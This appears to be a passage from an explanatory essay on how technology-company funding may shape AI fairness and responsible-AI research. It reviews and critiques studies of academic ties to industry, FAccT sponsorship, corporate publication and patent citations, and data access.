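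Finally, companies can shift attention from their products to the people who use them. Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels that discourage users from sharing false stories. Such research can be correct and useful but still leave the product unexamined. A fairness equivalent would be to study how women could write more confident LinkedIn profiles instead of how the software ranks those profiles.

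Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, which show that each kind of influence is possible but not how common it is. One example is also inaccurate. They write that Google fired Timnit Gebru for refusing to retract published work, but the paper was still unpublished.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), the best-known version of this worry, compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking causes lung cancer, American tobacco companies promised in a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research fund, which by 1986 had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was good, but the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine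 was addictive and funded research into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla identify four benefits that tobacco companies sought from universities: a responsible image, influence over the universities' decisions, influence over research questions, and friendly experts to quote. They then looked for financial links between technology companies and computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Their table includes only professors whose websites or CVs gave enough information.

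| | Direct funding from a large technology company | Any financial link, including past jobs and student grants |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Professors who work on AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 88% (75 of 85) |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics or fairness | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The 97% figure that critics of the industry like to quote is based on 33 professors and includes links as slight as a student internship many years earlier. Another 16 professors had published on ethics but gave too little information to classify. If none of them had a link to industry, the figure would be 65%.

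Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely than other AI professors to have received direct funding, and the difference in the last column amounts to about three people. The figures therefore show that company money is common in AI departments, but not that companies favored those who wrote about ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money from technology companies can bias researchers whatever the donor intended, and that disclosing it reveals the problem without fixing it. They would prefer universities to cut or severely limit their ties to these companies. They do not claim that the companies set out to influence academics. Lawsuits exposed tobacco companies' internal plans to do so, but nobody has comparable documents from the technology industry.

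Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that their comparison between technology and tobacco companies is imperfect. Most people think that technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harm from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from cancer. Separating academics from industry would also hinder research more in this field. Doctors could link smoking to cancer without help from a cigarette maker, but they concede that critical research on AI is nearly impossible if companies keep their systems closed.

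### Sponsorship at the fairness conference

The fairness conference FAccT has depended on company money from the start. Google sponsored each of its first three meetings, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after the dispute over Gebru's paper.

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 918 people connected with the conference, but only 60 replied. Their complaints included outsized links with industry, and they asked the organisers to be more open about those links. People with a grievance may have been the most likely to reply.

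Laufer and colleagues also sorted the papers by subject and found that machine learning and mathematical work on fairness dominated, at the expense of broader questions of AI policy. A corporate preference for technical problems could explain this, but computer scientists may also be studying what they were trained to study, since three quarters of the respondents had a background in science or engineering.

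Researchers can also narrow a field through habit. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias published over ten years at FAccT and three other venues. About 80% dealt with gender and 30% with race or ethnicity, and 82% gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical one. Only 20 papers explained how to apply their findings to real systems. Ghosh and Wilson did not sort the papers by funding, so their review does not show whether company money contributed to the pattern. A company seems to have little reason to want researchers to neglect practical advice.

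FAccT still accepts sponsors. In its *Sponsorship Policy*, the organisers explain that outside money keeps the conference affordable for a wider range of people, but they acknowledge concerns about its independence and about "the legitimacy that the conference may confer on sponsors". The second concern is close to fairness-washing, since a company could gain a reputation for fairness by paying for a conference on the subject. In *Sponsorship Benefits*, from 2022, the organisers suggested levels of sponsorship and offered sponsors a single standard report on the conference, which they said would simplify administration.

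Authors disclose competing interests in a section at the end of their papers. In its guide for the 2026 conference, FAccT told authors to leave this section out of their first submission because it could reveal who they are. The rule remains in the 2027 guide, which was updated in August 2026.

Reviewers therefore judge a paper without knowing who paid for it. This stops them from favouring a famous laboratory, but also from following Bak-Coleman and colleagues' advice to consider whether a company's involvement could have biased a study. Authors could partly solve this with an anonymous statement, for example that the maker of the tested product funded the work. Checking such statements would take a lot of work, since FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full papers, up from 812 a year earlier.

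### What companies publish themselves

Companies also take credit for their own research. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google boasted of releasing more than 200 papers on responsible AI in 2020. Ahmed, Das and colleagues measured how common such research is across the industry in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024, revised January 2026). Its lead researcher also co-wrote the study of AI principles described earlier.

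The researchers began with 1,771 companies that held a US patent in AI. Of these, 519 had published at least one AI paper between 2010 and 2022, and about 179 of those (34.5%) had published on responsible AI. The researchers also compared the 100 companies that published the most AI research with 100 leading universities. The two groups produced comparable amounts of ordinary AI research, but responsible AI made up a smaller share of the companies' output.

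A program sorted the papers by subject, and 92.4% of the 500 decisions the researchers checked by hand were correct. This is limited evidence that the program could identify responsible AI papers, because they are so rare that it could miss all of them and still be right about most papers. But the researchers found the same pattern when they searched for keywords and when they used a language model to sort the papers.

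Company researchers also co-write a smaller share of responsible AI papers than of general AI papers, and the gap has grown. Between 2018 and 2022, they co-wrote a steady 20% to 23% of the papers at FAccT and two similar conferences, while their share at ten general AI conferences rose from 29% to 37%.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the subjects of 391 responsible AI papers written only by company researchers with those of 10,408 written only by academics. The company researchers concentrated on technical subjects such as explaining a model's decisions, improving its accuracy and making it fair. Academics wrote more about ethics, accountability, human rights and the environment.

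Companies therefore do address fairness, but they tend to treat it as a property of the software. The evidence for this is mixed. In a separate count of phrases at the three responsible AI conferences, company researchers used "fairness metrics" and "criminal justice" less often than academics did.

The comparison also leaves out papers that academics and company researchers wrote together. That makes it easier to tell the two groups apart, but the study can't show whether working with a company changes what an academic studies. The clear difference between the groups is some evidence that companies' priorities had not taken over university research by 2022.

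### Do companies use the research?

Ahmed and colleagues then looked for signs that companies apply responsible AI research to their inventions. Patents cite the research they build on, so the researchers counted how many different papers US patents had cited.

| | Responsible AI papers cited | Other AI papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with company authors, cited in any patent | 88 | 7,532 |
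| Papers with university authors, cited in any patent | 396 | 15,236 |
| Papers with company authors, cited in AI patents | 3 | 1,438 |
| Papers with university authors, cited in AI patents | 17 | 1,949 |

These counts may exaggerate the neglect, because there are far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. The researchers use a reference rate of 2.5 responsible AI papers for every 100 other AI papers. If that were the true rate and patents cited both kinds equally often, the second row would include about 381 responsible AI papers from universities. The actual number is 396, though the researchers say this is slightly too high because of misclassified papers. The same calculation for company papers gives 188, but the actual number is 88, so companies' responsible AI papers do seem to have influenced patents less than expected.

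The figures for AI patents are lower still, but the patent data end in 2018, the year of the first FAccT conference, so inventors had had little time to read the research or build on it.

Patents are also a poor record of fairness work. A company can retrain a facial analysis model on more varied photographs without patenting anything. IBM has released a free toolkit with more than 70 fairness measures, which anyone can use without citing a paper. The patent results are therefore weak evidence that companies publish responsible AI research for show.

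Some of the study's other findings count against that charge. IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible AI research at rates similar to those of elite universities, and their patents cited it more than other companies' patents did. Of the 50 most cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences, half had at least one company author and six had only company authors. Company researchers were more than twice as common among these papers as at the conferences overall.

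Their success suggests that other researchers find the work valuable, but it also gives a few companies strong influence over what the rest of the field reads. Google's researchers contributed to ten of the 50 papers and Microsoft's to nine.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to March 2025 in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They examined 1,178 papers from five leading companies and six American universities on the safety and reliability of generative AI. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' research, while the companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release.

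Strauss and colleagues go too far in concluding that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias. They left out system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, which often contain the results of bias tests. They found that neither academics nor companies had written much about the areas where bias can lose someone a job. A search of about 5,100 papers on generative AI for words such as "hiring", "recruiting" and "marketing" turned up the equivalent of 16 university papers and five company papers.

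### Undeclared ties in social media research

The most careful measurement of academics' ties comes from a related field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for funding, jobs and joint papers that linked the 1,210 authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted a tie if it fell within the period set by the journal, three to five years.

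At least one author had a disclosable tie in 49% of the papers, but a reader could find a tie to industry in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. The researchers think authors often don't realise that a past grant or joint paper counts, and they don't accuse anyone of hiding ties.

Most individual authors had no tie at all. About 21% had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. The figure for papers is much higher because a single author is enough. If 21% of authors have a tie, the chance that a randomly chosen team of three includes at least one of them is

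1 − 0.79<sup>3</sup> = 51%

The same arithmetic affects the study's estimate that only one paper in five was free of industry ties among its authors, editor and reviewers. About a third of the academic editors had ties, as did 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named. But there were only 82 of these reviewers, and the researchers assumed that anonymous reviewers were similar. The study's definition of a tie is also much weaker than what most people mean by industry influence. A paper counts as tied if one reviewer recently wrote something with a Microsoft employee, even if the paper is about a different company, such as X.

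In another respect, the study probably understates the ties. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Consulting fees, shares and unrestricted gifts are even harder to find.

Industry ties also varied by subject. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. In research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, they were about as common as in the field as a whole. This fits the idea that companies draw researchers' attention towards users, but only two of the five subjects differed from the average.

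Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't say what caused the difference. Companies may have changed what researchers study, or chosen people who already studied subjects the companies liked, as in the example with the 20 grants. Researchers who want to study users may also need a company's help more often than other researchers do. The study compared subjects but not conclusions, so it doesn't show that authors with ties were more favorable to the platforms.

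The same four researchers also wrote the 2025 article on how companies influence research, so they had a theory to defend. They declared a few industry ties of their own, including a place on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018. They did not release their data because it would identify individual academics, which is understandable but makes the results harder to check.

### AI papers with company funding

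In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. About half of the papers had public or non-profit funding, far more than had company funding. These figures may miss some support, because authors sometimes forget to mention a sponsor and may not list free computing power as funding.

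Company-funded papers received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The difference may arise because companies choose better researchers, pay for more expensive experiments or fund popular tools that their users have to cite.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. The comparison exaggerates the gap because papers in the second group needed far more citations to count. The researchers counted 570 company-funded papers with at least 570 citations each and 893 other funded papers with at least 893 each, then divided each count by the size of its group. The overall correlation between funding and citations was 0.133, which would normally mean that funding explains about 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% they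 state.

Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. Some researchers therefore describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, but papers with public funding or no funding cited their own category even more disproportionately. Company-funded papers also drew on an only slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none.

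Neither this study nor the one on social media measured fairness research, and an association between company ties and a subject does not show that the ties influenced anyone. The social media results make it plausible that fairness researchers have many undeclared ties and that these are more common in some subjects than others. To find out, someone would have to repeat the search for undeclared ties among fairness researchers, then check whether those with ties test their sponsors' products less often or report smaller gaps between groups.

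### What only companies can supply

Cutting all ties would also remove some of the best evidence about fairness. Only LinkedIn could test its re-ranked lists on real recruiters, and Bommasani and colleagues discovered pymetrics' uneven results for black applicants because the company gave them its records. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold similar records for chatbots, including users' requests, the models' answers and reports of failures, but share little of this with outsiders.

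In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise obtain and helps their ideas reach products, and they don't want complete separation from industry either. They recommend that independent boards, not companies, decide who gets access, and that governments require companies to disclose at least what experiments they run. They also want more public money for researchers without industry ties. Such funding has become harder to find since 2025.

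The European Union's Digital Services Act provides a basis for compulsory access to data from large online platforms, but it would not help researchers study a hiring program that a vendor sells directly to employers. Strauss and colleagues suggest a broader system in which approved academics could see limited samples of a company's records, accredited auditors could see more, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would receive some legal protection, because the records might reveal discrimination that people could sue over.

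Until such rules exist, the independence of this research depends largely on the terms a company accepts. In the research on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experiment, and the project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study, which made its platforms look less harmful than usual. By contrast, pymetrics had no right to edit or veto the research on its records. Those records covered past decisions, which the company could not improve for the study, though another company might hand over incomplete records.
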